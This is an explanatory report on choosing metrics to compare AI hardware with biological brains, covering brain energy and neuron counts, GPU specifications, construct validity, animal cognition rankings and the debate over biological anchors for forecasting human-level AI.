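# Choosing a Metric to Compare AI Computation with Biological Brains

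## What can be measured in a brain and in a computer

Comparing an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a biological brain means comparing a quantity measured in a machine with one measured in an animal, usually a human. Common quantities include electrical power, arithmetic operations per second, memory, the total computation used in learning, and scores on tasks. Engineers make these comparisons to judge how efficient their hardware is, and forecasters make them to guess how much computing a machine would need to match a person. Each quantity is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or capability. The choice of proxy can change the answer by several factors of ten.

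### The brain

Neurons are the cells that carry a brain's signals. A neuron sends its output down a long fibre as a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about two milliseconds. The fibre meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can make it release a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. If these changes together raise the voltage enough, that neuron fires a spike too. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes those strengths. One spike arriving at one synapse counts as one synaptic operation, which many comparisons treat as the brain's counterpart of a multiplication followed by an addition.

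Nearly every comparison uses four numbers for the brain, some more reliable than others: a power of about 20 watts, 86 billion neurons, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), and a mean firing rate near one spike per neuron per second, or 1 hertz (Hz). *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses all four, with a mean firing rate of 0.7 Hz.

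The brain's power use is the most certain of these figures. The brain runs on glucose, and physiologists can measure how much it takes from the blood. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for the whole brain in young adults. Glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules per gram, so the brain gets 1.2 kilojoules a minute, which is 20 joules a second, or 20 watts. The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy but makes up 2% of its weight, according to *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

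Researchers have also counted neurons, though in very few people. The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) reconstructed the individual counts from the published summary. They run from about 79 to 95 billion, and from them he calculated that the average for men probably lies between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found used the same method on five elderly women and gives a range of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap between the two studies. The figure of 86 billion is therefore far less exact than it looks, but the uncertainty hardly matters for a comparison that spans factors of a thousand.

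Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting them in small samples and scaling up, because no one has counted them in a whole brain. For the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, Lennie's table lists 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, an area of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres. The product is about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex alone. *On human nanoscale synaptome* instead multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two cells. Both methods multiply one uncertain average by another, and the usual range of estimates spans a factor of ten.

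The firing rate is the least certain of the four. For decades experimenters pushed a metal electrode through the cortex until they found an active neuron. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* explains that this biased the record towards fast-firing cells. Lennie instead estimated the rate from the cortex's energy use. The cortex burns enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, every minute. About half of that is used to pump ions back across cell membranes, and most of the pumping keeps silent cells ready to fire. This leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 molecules a minute for spikes. A spike uses about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules for pumping, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, so each neuron can fire 0.16 spikes a second on average. When Lennie adjusted every doubtful assumption to lower the energy needed per spike, the estimate rose to 0.94.

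*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* notes that other authors have assumed average rates as high as 5 Hz, and that some neurons fire 500 or more times a second while others are almost silent. A mean of 1 Hz could therefore be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction, and few neurons fire at close to that rate. Any estimate of the brain's synaptic operations per second multiplies the mean rate by the number of synapses, so it is subject to the uncertainty in both.

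### The chip

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many thousands of simple calculations at the same time. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, with instructions for multiplying inputs by those numbers and adding up the products. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Manufacturers write the rate as "FLOPS", with a prefix. A teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second and a petaFLOPS is 10^15.

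How fast a chip calculates depends on numerical precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, but are rounded more coarsely. The H100, a GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022, is still the standard machine in comparisons with the brain. NVIDIA's specifications list its speed as 34 teraFLOPS with 64-bit numbers and 3,958 teraFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, a more than hundredfold difference.

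NVIDIA's datasheet lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, a common precision for AI work. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, meaning that a set share of the model's parameters are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, at about 989 teraFLOPS, or almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the listed figure in place of this "dense" speed would overstate the chip's speed by a factor of two.

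A computer has to move data as well as do arithmetic on it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory for a model's parameters and can carry them to the circuits that do the multiplying at 3.35 terabytes a second, a rate called its bandwidth. A model of 10 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills 10 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip reads all the parameters once, which takes about 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, would take about a hundredth of a millisecond at full speed, so nearly all the time is spent moving data. Moving data can also use far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures by which fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A brain has no comparable movement of data between memory and processor,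 because a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it applies it.

A model is trained and run in separate phases. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. The parameters normally stay fixed after that, and applying them to new inputs is called inference. Olin-Ammentorp points out that brains have no such division, since a person can take in something new and use it at once. The brain's 20 watts therefore power both learning and doing, whereas a chip running a trained model uses no energy for learning.

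The H100 is now two generations old. Its 2026 successor, the Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reaches 4 petaFLOPS at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, all without sparsity, according to NVIDIA's current specifications. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. That figure includes cooling, networking and every other processor in the building, so it needs correcting before it can be compared with the H100's 700 watts. The specifications have also changed since the January launch, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. NVIDIA now lists 19.2.

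| | Human brain | H100 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | about 20 W (measured) | up to 700 W (maker's ceiling) | about 2.5 kW (share of a whole site) |
| Signalling cells | 86 billion neurons (counted in four brains) | no counterpart | no counterpart |
| Storage | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (inferred) | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Activity or speed | about 1 spike per neuron per second (inferred) | about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits (stated peak) | 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits (stated peak) |
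| Memory bandwidth | no counterpart | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |

### What kind of number each figure is

Energy and operations are resources that a system uses as it works. Memory and peak speed are capacities, the most a system can hold or do, and they stay the same when it is idle. A solved task is a result. Only the power row has the same unit in every column, and even there the entries differ in kind. The brain's 20 watts is the power it actually uses, while the H100's 700 watts is the most the chip may draw, and it draws less when lightly loaded.

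Speeds are also hard to compare, because NVIDIA's 989 teraFLOPS is a peak that real programs seldom reach, while a count of the brain's synaptic operations starts from an average level of activity. The brain does not have the energy for every neuron to fire at the hundred spikes a second that single cells can manage, so that rate cannot serve as an equivalent peak. By Lennie's estimate, an average of only 13 spikes a second across the cortex would take more energy than the whole body normally consumes.

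What a brain produces can also vary while its energy use stays nearly constant. Quanta Magazine reports that effortful thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest, so a person proving a theorem uses nearly the same amount of energy as a person looking out of the window. An hour's energy use therefore shows how much energy a brain needs to keep running, but almost nothing about what it produced in that hour.

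Rates also need to be distinguished from totals. Power is a rate and energy is a total. Likewise, FLOP/s is a rate and FLOP is a total, but the two are easy to confuse because they are often written "FLOPS" and "FLOPs". Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model, and a commentator compares this with an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Dividing the total by the rate gives a billion seconds, so one brain would take about 32 years to perform that much computation at the estimated rate. A commentator who ignored the units could wrongly conclude that training the model required a billion brains.

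Comparing two rates can also mislead if they count different events. A GPU's internal clock ticks about a billion times a second, while a synapse fires perhaps 1 to 100 times. These rates don't show that AI systems think millions of times faster than humans, as people sometimes conclude, because a clock tick completes no useful piece of thought. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* makes this objection and estimates the time per token instead. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, a large matrix multiplication (the bulk operation of a neural network) has to take about 100 microseconds to use the chip well, and a typical language model needs about 200 of them in a row for each token. Each token therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second in sequence, which is not far from human reading speed. These figures are specific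 to the hardware of that time, but the objection to counting clock ticks applies to later hardware too.

How a chip compares with a brain depends on the metric. The same essay puts the brain at around 10^15 FLOP/s, which makes one H100 equal to one brain in speed. But the H100 uses 35 times as much power, and its memory is some 700 to 7,000 times smaller if Olin-Ammentorp is right that the brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes. The answers also differ for the newer Rubin GPU. It equals four brains at its 16-bit speed and 35 at its 4-bit speed, but by the same storage estimate its memory is still at least 200 times smaller than the brain's.

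## State the question, then test the candidate quantity

An H100 can equal one brain or a small fraction of one, depending on the metric, so anyone comparing the two has to decide first what question the comparison should answer. Six questions come up often, and a quantity that helps answer one can be useless for another.

| Question | A quantity that bears on it | A quantity that does not |
|---|---|---|
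| Is human-level AI physically possible? | Power and size of a working brain | Price of a chip |
| When will it arrive? | Growth in training compute, and the capability gained from it | The brain's 20 watts |
| What will it cost to run? | Price of the hardware time and electricity for an hour's work | Number of synapses in a brain |
| How many AI workers could a stock of chips support? | Total speed of the chips, divided by the speed one worker needs | Number of different models |
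| What is its environmental burden? | Energy use of whole sites, with the emissions from power generation and chip making | Peak FLOP/s |
| How can engineers design better chips? | Energy per operation and per byte moved | The industry's total energy use |

People often confuse whether human-level AI is possible with when it will arrive. The human brain proves that physics allows human intelligence in 1.5 kilograms of matter at 20 watts, but it doesn't show how long engineers will need to find a design that works as well. Predicting a date requires a trend, such as the growth in training compute (all the operations used to train a model), and evidence of how much capability each increase has brought.

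People can also treat an estimate of running cost as a forecast without noticing. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, estimated that hardware able to pass signals around as fast as a brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, as she guessed, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, and a machine could then compete with well-paid people. This is a forecast of hardware prices, and it is a forecast of AI only if hardware of that speed is enough for human-level AI. Grace states this condition, but hardware prices can't confirm it.

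The number of AI workers a site can support depends on both the speed of its chips and the computation each worker needs. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site of 40,000 Rubin GPUs has a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. It could support 160,000 workers if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, a common guess for the brain, or 16 million if each needs 10^13. Counting models would not give the number of workers, because one model can fill many roles at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives the example of a single model on one cluster of GPUs that provides conversation for a hundred different virtual friends.

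The same site would use 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a year at full power. That figure directly measures part of the environmental burden. Peak speed is irrelevant to that burden, since two sites of equal speed can use very different amounts of energy. A chip designer needs to know the energy used per operation and per byte moved, because the site's total doesn't show where a better design could save energy.

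### Construct validity

A quantity that stands for capability needs more careful checking, because nobody can compare it with capability itself. Psychologists met this problem when they designed tests of personality and intelligence. They say a test has construct validity if its scores are evidence about the construct, the thing they want to measure. Two signs of this are that the test's results agree with those of other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and agree less well with those of tests of something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both criteria to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

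AI researchers now apply the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they score models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Any two of these can be mismatched, so a model that reasons well may lose marks for getting the answer format wrong. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

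The same criticism applies to comparisons of brains with chips, which usually lack one of the three parts. The phenomenon is capability and the metric is FLOP/s or watts, but no task connects them. The link between the resource and the capability is then an assumption that needs its own evidence.

### Seven tests of a proxy

The seven tests below were compiled for this report, and no published standard contains all of them. Work on construct validity supports two of them, the tests for stated uncertainty and successful prediction. The other five address errors that are easy to make when comparing brains with machines. The tests for matching definitions, measurements and boundaries matter in every comparison, while the remaining four matter only when the quantity stands for capability.

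**The metric should have the same definition for brains and computers.** Power meets this test, because a watt means the same in a brain and in a chip. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, does not. On a computer, it is the score on a benchmark in which the machine builds a large graph, a network of points and links, and follows the links as fast as it can. A brain cannot run this benchmark, so Grace counts spikes crossing synapses instead, reasoning that a brain is already a graph of neurons. This may be a good analogy, but it compares two different measurements.

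**The quantity should be measurable on both sides, with stated uncertainty.** The number of neurons in the cortex passes this test for a comparison between species. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion for humans, so the figure is uncertain by a factor of two. The brain's overall capacity to process information fails the test because nobody can measure everything it depends on across a whole brain. In a summary for the research group Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver points out that it depends on the number of connections, the distances between neurons, the speed of their signals and how soon each can fire again. He also warns that the metrics that are easiest to measure tend to be the least accurate.

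Comparing the brain's 20 watts with a Rubin GPU's share of site power is inconsistent, because only the GPU figure includes cooling. The human body also cools and supplies its brain, so the body's total of about 100 watts is a closer match. The size of this adjustment varies by species. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* gives the brain's share of the body's energy as 8% in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20 to 25% in humans. Counting the whole body therefore multiplies the mouse figure by about 12 and the human figure by 4 or 5.

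If the question is what limits performance, memory bandwidth passes the test for an H100 serving a single user, and peak FLOP/s fails. The chip spends nearly all its time reading memory, so doubling the bandwidth would almost halve the time per token, while doubling peak FLOP/s would save almost no time. The result can reverse when a chip serves many users together, because they share each memory read while the arithmetic grows with every user.

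**A stable conversion rate.** The conversion rate is how much capability a design gets from one unit of a resource. It is stable for identical chips running one fixed model, where twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users. For training compute, the rate rises over several years because developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations.

A proxy chosen because it fits the known cases should also fit new ones. The encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size, fails this test. Humans score highest, at 7 or 8, which is why researchers came to regard EQ as the best proxy for cognitive ability, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). But African elephants score 1.3, level with camels and squirrels, and capuchin monkeys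 score higher than the great apes, which behave more flexibly. *A farewell to EQ* recommends that primate researchers stop using it.

Absolute brain size has predicted cognitive ability better than encephalization quotient. *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability* (Deaner, Isler and colleagues, 2007) reached this conclusion by comparing non-human primates. *The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014) tested 36 species on two problem-solving tasks, and absolute brain volume was again the best predictor. This check was only partly independent, because 23 of the 36 species were primates.

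The metric should be hard to raise without raising capability. A chip's listed speed fails this test because a manufacturer can double it by assuming sparsity, which makes no model more capable. A score on newly written tasks comes closer to passing. Bean and colleagues prefer new tasks to reused ones partly because a model may have seen the reused ones in its training data.

### Ranking animals by their brains

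Animal brains are a good trial for these tests because they all consist of neurons but differ greatly in size and design. The question is whether any of four candidate quantities (brain mass, total neurons, cortical neurons and brain power consumption) ranks species by cognitive ability. Cognitive ability has no unit, so we have to rely on cases where the order is fairly clear. Humans should rank above elephants and whales, and ravens should rank close to the great apes.

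Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested ravens directly in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted a set of tasks designed for apes so that ravens could respond by pointing with their beaks, and gave it to eight hand-raised birds at four ages between 4 and 16 months. The tasks covered hidden food, quantities, cause and effect, and human gestures. The young ravens scored much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, causes and social tasks, but had difficulty with some other parts. Eight birds are a small sample, and tasks designed for primates may understate what a raven can do.

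| | Human | African elephant | Sperm whale | Raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.5 kg | 4.6 kg | about 8 kg | about 14 g |
| Total neurons | 86 billion | 257 billion | uncertain | about 2 billion (estimated) |
| Cortical neurons | about 16 billion | 5.6 billion | uncertain | no layered cortex |
| Brain power | 20 W (measured) | 20 to 60 W (estimated) | about 80 W (estimated) | about 0.2 W (estimated) |

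Brain mass puts whales and elephants above humans. Robert Deaner acknowledged this problem in *Bigger is smarter* (2007), a press release about his primate study. He thought completely correcting for body size was a mistake, but some correction was probably necessary because a larger body needs more of the brain for its upkeep. Without any correction, he said, it would be hard to explain why men have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ.

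Ravens are an exception in the other direction. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) describes an experiment by Kabadayi and colleagues in which a bird learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenters then swap in a transparent tube, and a bird with poor self-control reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Among ten bird species, absolute brain volume predicted success better than brain volume corrected for body size. Brain size also predicted performance among primates, but not between the two groups. Ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times larger, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times larger.

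**Total neurons** corrects for differences in neuron density between brains. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues divided the right half of one adult male elephant's brain into 381 pieces, counted the cells in each and doubled the result. They found 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure, so elephants again rank above humans. The cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps to control movement, contained 97.5% of them. The researchers suggest that elephants need so many there to control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to restrict its movement.

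The raven's neuron count has to be an estimate. Chappell reports that songbird and parrot brains hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) lists about 73,000 neurons per milligram for macaques and baboons. At twice that density, a raven's 14-gram brain would hold about 2 billion. The ratio varies between species, and is only 1.5 in an example from Scientific American, where a macaw's 20-gram brain holds as many neurons as a squirrel monkey's 30-gram one. Still, 2 billion is about a fifteenth of the 30 billion Herculano-Houzel estimates for an orangutan, so counting neurons reduces the mismatch between ravens and apes without removing it. Bees are a more extreme exception. Shriver notes that they play and can recognise an object by one sense after encountering it through another,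 although they have far fewer neurons than any mammal.

The number of **cortical neurons** puts humans and elephants in the right order. The elephant's cortex is twice as heavy as the human cortex but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion. The human count is uncertain, but even the lowest figure in the three studies, 7.2 billion, is higher than the elephant's. Elephants are harder to rank against apes. Two papers estimate the orangutan's cortical neurons without counting them. Herculano-Houzel's 2011 paper gives 5.5 billion, which would put the orangutan level with the elephant, while the 2014 paper she wrote with colleagues gives about 9 billion.

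The elephant is also weaker evidence than it seems. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best proxy was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, which the elephant's enormous cerebellum contradicts. Leaving out the cerebellum removes the contradiction, but the elephant is then not independent evidence for the narrower proxy.

Large whales could provide a better check. Older counts gave some whales more cortical neurons than humans, and critics used them as evidence against the proxy. One group of these critics, Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, has now withdrawn the argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), because a new study of a northern minke whale suggests the older counts were far too high. This removes an objection, but a result from one species is weak evidence about the sperm whale.

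Cortical neuron count fails the test of common definition for ravens, because birds have no layered cortex. Researchers substitute the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds most closely to the cortex. Even if all of a raven's 2 billion neurons were in the pallium, it would have only a quarter of the 8 billion that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate for the chimpanzee's cortex. The true gap must be wider, but this is still the smallest mismatch among the four candidates.

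**Brain power** is a promising metric, but it could rank elephants level with humans or well above them, depending on how their power is estimated. It is promising because Herculano-Houzel found that a neuron's energy use hardly depends on the size of the brain. Across three rodents and three primates, including humans, the number of neurons varied by a factor of 1,213 and the glucose used per neuron by a factor of only 1.4. But the sample contained no elephant or whale. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, so at the average rate for the whole brain it would need three times the power, or 60 watts. But a cortical neuron uses nearly 20 times as much energy as a cerebellar one, and most of an elephant's neurons are cerebellar. Adding up cortex and cerebellum separately at Herculano-Houzel's rates gives the elephant almost exactly the human total of 20 watts. In *Global and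 regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, Karbowski (2007) found that brain energy use rises with brain volume to the power 0.86, which gives about 52 watts for the elephant and 80 for the sperm whale.

The conversion rate from watts to neurons also differs between birds and mammals. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) measured pigeons and found that a watt supports about three times as many neurons in a pigeon as in a mammal. If raven neurons use as little energy as pigeon neurons, a raven's brain runs on about 0.2 watts. By Herculano-Houzel's rule, an orangutan's brain uses nearly 9 watts, about 45 times as much. Ranking brains by wattage therefore puts ravens even further below the apes than ranking them by mass does.

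Another weakness of neuron counts is that they closely follow body size. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains 78 to 82% of the variation in forebrain neurons across mammals, and about 90% among primates. Humans have roughly the number expected of a primate of their weight. Neuron counts therefore fail on discriminant validity, because they partly measure body size. Other researchers still consider forebrain neurons the best brain-based proxy. Caspar and colleagues reply that few studies have tested the counts directly, and that results within species conflict. For example, guppies bred for larger brains do better on cognitive tests, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not.

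The four candidates work best for comparing closely related animals, whose brains share a design, and worst for comparing birds with mammals. Birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago, but both still compute with neurons and synapses. A GPU has neither, so a proxy that is off by a factor of 25 for a raven could be off by much more for a machine.

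## Ask whether equal resource use shows anything: the 20-watt argument

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects resource comparisons as a basis for forecasting AI, however carefully the resource is measured. The piece is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky also wrote the lines of the forecasters he disagrees with. He objects to biological anchors, which are quantities estimated from biology and used to guess what human-level AI will require. In an early example from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that human-level AI would arrive at about the time supercomputers matched his estimate of the brain's operations per second.

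Yudkowsky replies with the brain's power use. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If matching the brain's use of a resource were evidence of matching its ability, this would be as true of energy as of operations.
- Nobody concludes that a computer will be intelligent because it runs on 20 watts.
- So matching the brain's operations is no evidence of intelligence either.

Many laptops run on about 20 watts, so judging by power use would make them equal to a brain. He calls this fault "proving too much". A pattern of reasoning that also supports an absurd conclusion cannot be valid in general.

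Yudkowsky also argues that the pattern fails because brains and machines use resources in completely different ways. This is obvious for energy, which neurons spend pumping ions across membranes and chips spend switching transistors, so we can easily see that equal wattage means nothing. In his view, comparing operations looks more sensible only because we know much less about how a brain turns operations into thought, or how the first human-level AI will do it, and anyone who learned the details would find differences just as large.

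### The amount needed keeps changing

Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of human-level AI depends on the computing power available in a given year (H), what researchers know about building minds (K), and how much computing power they would need with that knowledge, R(K). Human-level AI becomes possible in the first year when H is at least R(K).

Forecasters can plot H, but they have no good way to plot K and know almost nothing about R. The brain gives them only one figure, the power that evolution's design uses, and engineers don't build things the way evolution does. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and a computer matches it exactly. If running a mind with today's knowledge would require 10^18 FLOP/s, the computer falls short by a factor of a thousand. If better knowledge reduced the requirement to 10^12, the same computer could run a thousand minds, although its match with the brain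 would be unchanged.

A reliable trend doesn't help predict when something will happen if the threshold is unknown. Yudkowsky's joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science" states that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could work out when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

He does claim that the requirement, R, falls over time, because researchers rarely lose knowledge. He is also confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain, partly because chips can do far more steps in sequence and partly because brains use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. If he is right, R will eventually drop below the brain's figure, but this doesn't tell us in which year.

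In the dialogue, Moravec reasonably argues that evolution has no foresight, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution needed, they should be able to work out how to organise it. Yudkowsky answers that the supercomputers of 1988 should then have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and they didn't. Small brains are a useful check because computers would match them first if equal operations led to equal ability.

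### Are operations closer to the cause than watts?

The premise that energy and operations should be treated alike is the easiest to attack. A forecaster can believe that operations matter without believing that every resource does. An electric heater can draw as much power as an H100 but computes nothing, so operations are at least more closely related than energy to what makes a computer useful. They are still not sufficient, because a chip that multiplies zeros all day also performs many operations.

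Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation Open Philanthropy, developed this objection. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, lists what would have to be true before he took a comparison of watts seriously:

- Researchers could separate the power that does meaningful computing from the power that is wasted.
- AI performance improved systematically as this useful power increased.
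- Machines were only now coming within a few factors of ten of the brain's power.
- AI was only now succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech recognition.
- Insect-like abilities had appeared at about an insect's power.
- No better metric had the same properties.

Power use fails the timing condition, because computers used far more than 20 watts long before they could recognise speech. It also fails the last condition. Karnofsky thinks computation is the better metric because he expects extra power to be useful mainly for extra computation.

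Operations do better on this list, though still imperfectly. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a review of the dispute, reports estimates of the brain's useful operations from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. That range is so wide that it's hard to tell when a machine has come close to the brain.

The evidence about insects is thin too. Alexander describes a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, judged that DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft used about as much computation as a honeybee and seemed about as impressive. He asks what they are supposed to be impressive at, since they have no task in common. Yudkowsky's spider example points the other way, but he doesn't compare the animal and the machine on the same task either. The check is a good idea, but nobody in the dispute has carried it out properly.

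Karnofsky has another reason for preferring operations. He thinks human scientists are more likely to approach the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. He offers this as a starting assumption. The nearest thing to evidence is a set of comparisons between natural and engineered designs that Alexander reproduces. The natural designs are usually better, by margins that range across five orders of magnitude. Cotra used such comparisons to assume that AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. Alexander points out that the ratios change over time. A few decades ago, human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's, and in a few more decades it may be better.

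In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, the researcher Carl Shulman uses the history of AI to defend including compute in forecasts. He notes that the computing power used for AI has grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour applied to it has grown by only a few. Compute also helps indirectly, because researchers with more of it can run more experiments and try methods that were previously too slow. He concludes that a forecast should use compute, labour and time, and give most attention to compute because it has changed most.

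Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't follow. She argued that labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so a constant number of researchers still produces steadily better algorithms. If compute grows while algorithms improve, their histories alone can't show which caused the progress. Shulman agreed with that last point, but cited evidence that can separate their effects, such as results from running old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware. He thinks this evidence shows that hardware contributed more.

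Shulman's argument is good evidence that AI forecasts should include compute rather than watts. But it doesn't show that the threshold for human-level ability is the brain's level of compute. Growth in compute could explain most of the progress in AI even if human-level ability required a thousand times more or a thousand times fewer operations than the brain performs.

### The soft upper bound

Cotra's report is the main modern target of the dialogue. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that performs about as many operations as a brain, then asked when somebody could afford it. Her median date was near 2050. A character called OpenPhil defends the method, and the lines Yudkowsky wrote for it include some of the best objections to his own view.

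The character suggests that the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound, an amount of computation that would probably be enough even if someone first finds a way that needs less. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the method works at all. He suspected that a model with the same architecture as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4, even if developers scaled it up to the size of a brain.

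OpenPhil then finds a tension between Yudkowsky's claims that the estimate is worthless and that it is too high. If the method would work, the computation it needs is an upper bound, and later discoveries can only make the estimate look too high. But if the method might not work, the true requirement could be higher, so nobody can call the estimate predictably too high. Yudkowsky admits there is "some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He says the biological estimate by itself provides very little information about dates, and that he believes Cotra's dates are too late because of his own view of AI progress.

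He also suggests that anyone who insists on using biology would do better with two figures than one. The upper figure is the computation evolution used to invent brains, which he puts at 10^43 operations, and the lower is the computation needed to run a single brain. Developers with no knowledge of how minds work might have to repeat something like evolution, and each advance moves them towards the lower figure. In his account, gradient descent, the training method behind current AI, has already moved them ten orders of magnitude in that direction. He still calls both figures bad anchors, but he grants that the pair can show a direction of change, which a single anchor cannot.

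Karnofsky defends the upper bound at more length in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He accepts most of the criticism. Cotra's calculation assumes that one enormous training run will produce AI, which he thinks is almost certainly wrong. It also treats compute as the only obstacle, though developers may lack suitable data or a way to let a model practise the hardest tasks. But he still thinks the estimate is useful for judging which dates would be surprising.

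Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 developers will be able to afford training runs larger than almost anyone thinks necessary. They will also have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, had not arrived by then. He would normally take that to mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof. He gives at least a 10% chance of arrival by 2036 and a two in three chance by 2100, and would accept a range of 25 to 75% for 2060. The calculation informs these judgements but leaves much uncertain, as the width of that range shows.

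The bound based on evolution is the safest, because it requires only that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. Karnofsky thinks we have good reason to believe this. But the bound is extremely loose. Cotra's figure for evolution is about 10^41 operations, and Alexander reports that a dollar bought about 10^17 in 2020. At that price, the computation would have cost about 10^24 dollars, or ten billion times the world's annual output. If prices keep falling, the bound could matter for a forecast covering the rest of the century, but it doesn't help with the next ten years.

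For the tighter bound, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree about an engineering fact. Karnofsky claims that something not too far from the GPT design, though not necessarily the exact design, would probably reach human level given decades of further work. Developers have since built models well beyond GPT-4 that are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, which supports Karnofsky's looser claim. It doesn't cleanly test Yudkowsky's guess, because developers changed the training methods as well as the scale. The evidence on both claims comes from the record of AI models and could not have come from measuring a brain.

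### Converting between the compute of different years

If better algorithms let developers do more with each operation, a forecaster might try to correct for this as economists correct prices for inflation. Mark Xu, another AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this in the comments. The forecaster would first estimate how many operations human-level AI would need with 2020 algorithms, then find how many 2020 operations one operation is worth in each later year. If that number rises smoothly, the forecaster can extend the trend to find the year when the supply of operations, converted to 2020 operations, meets the requirement.

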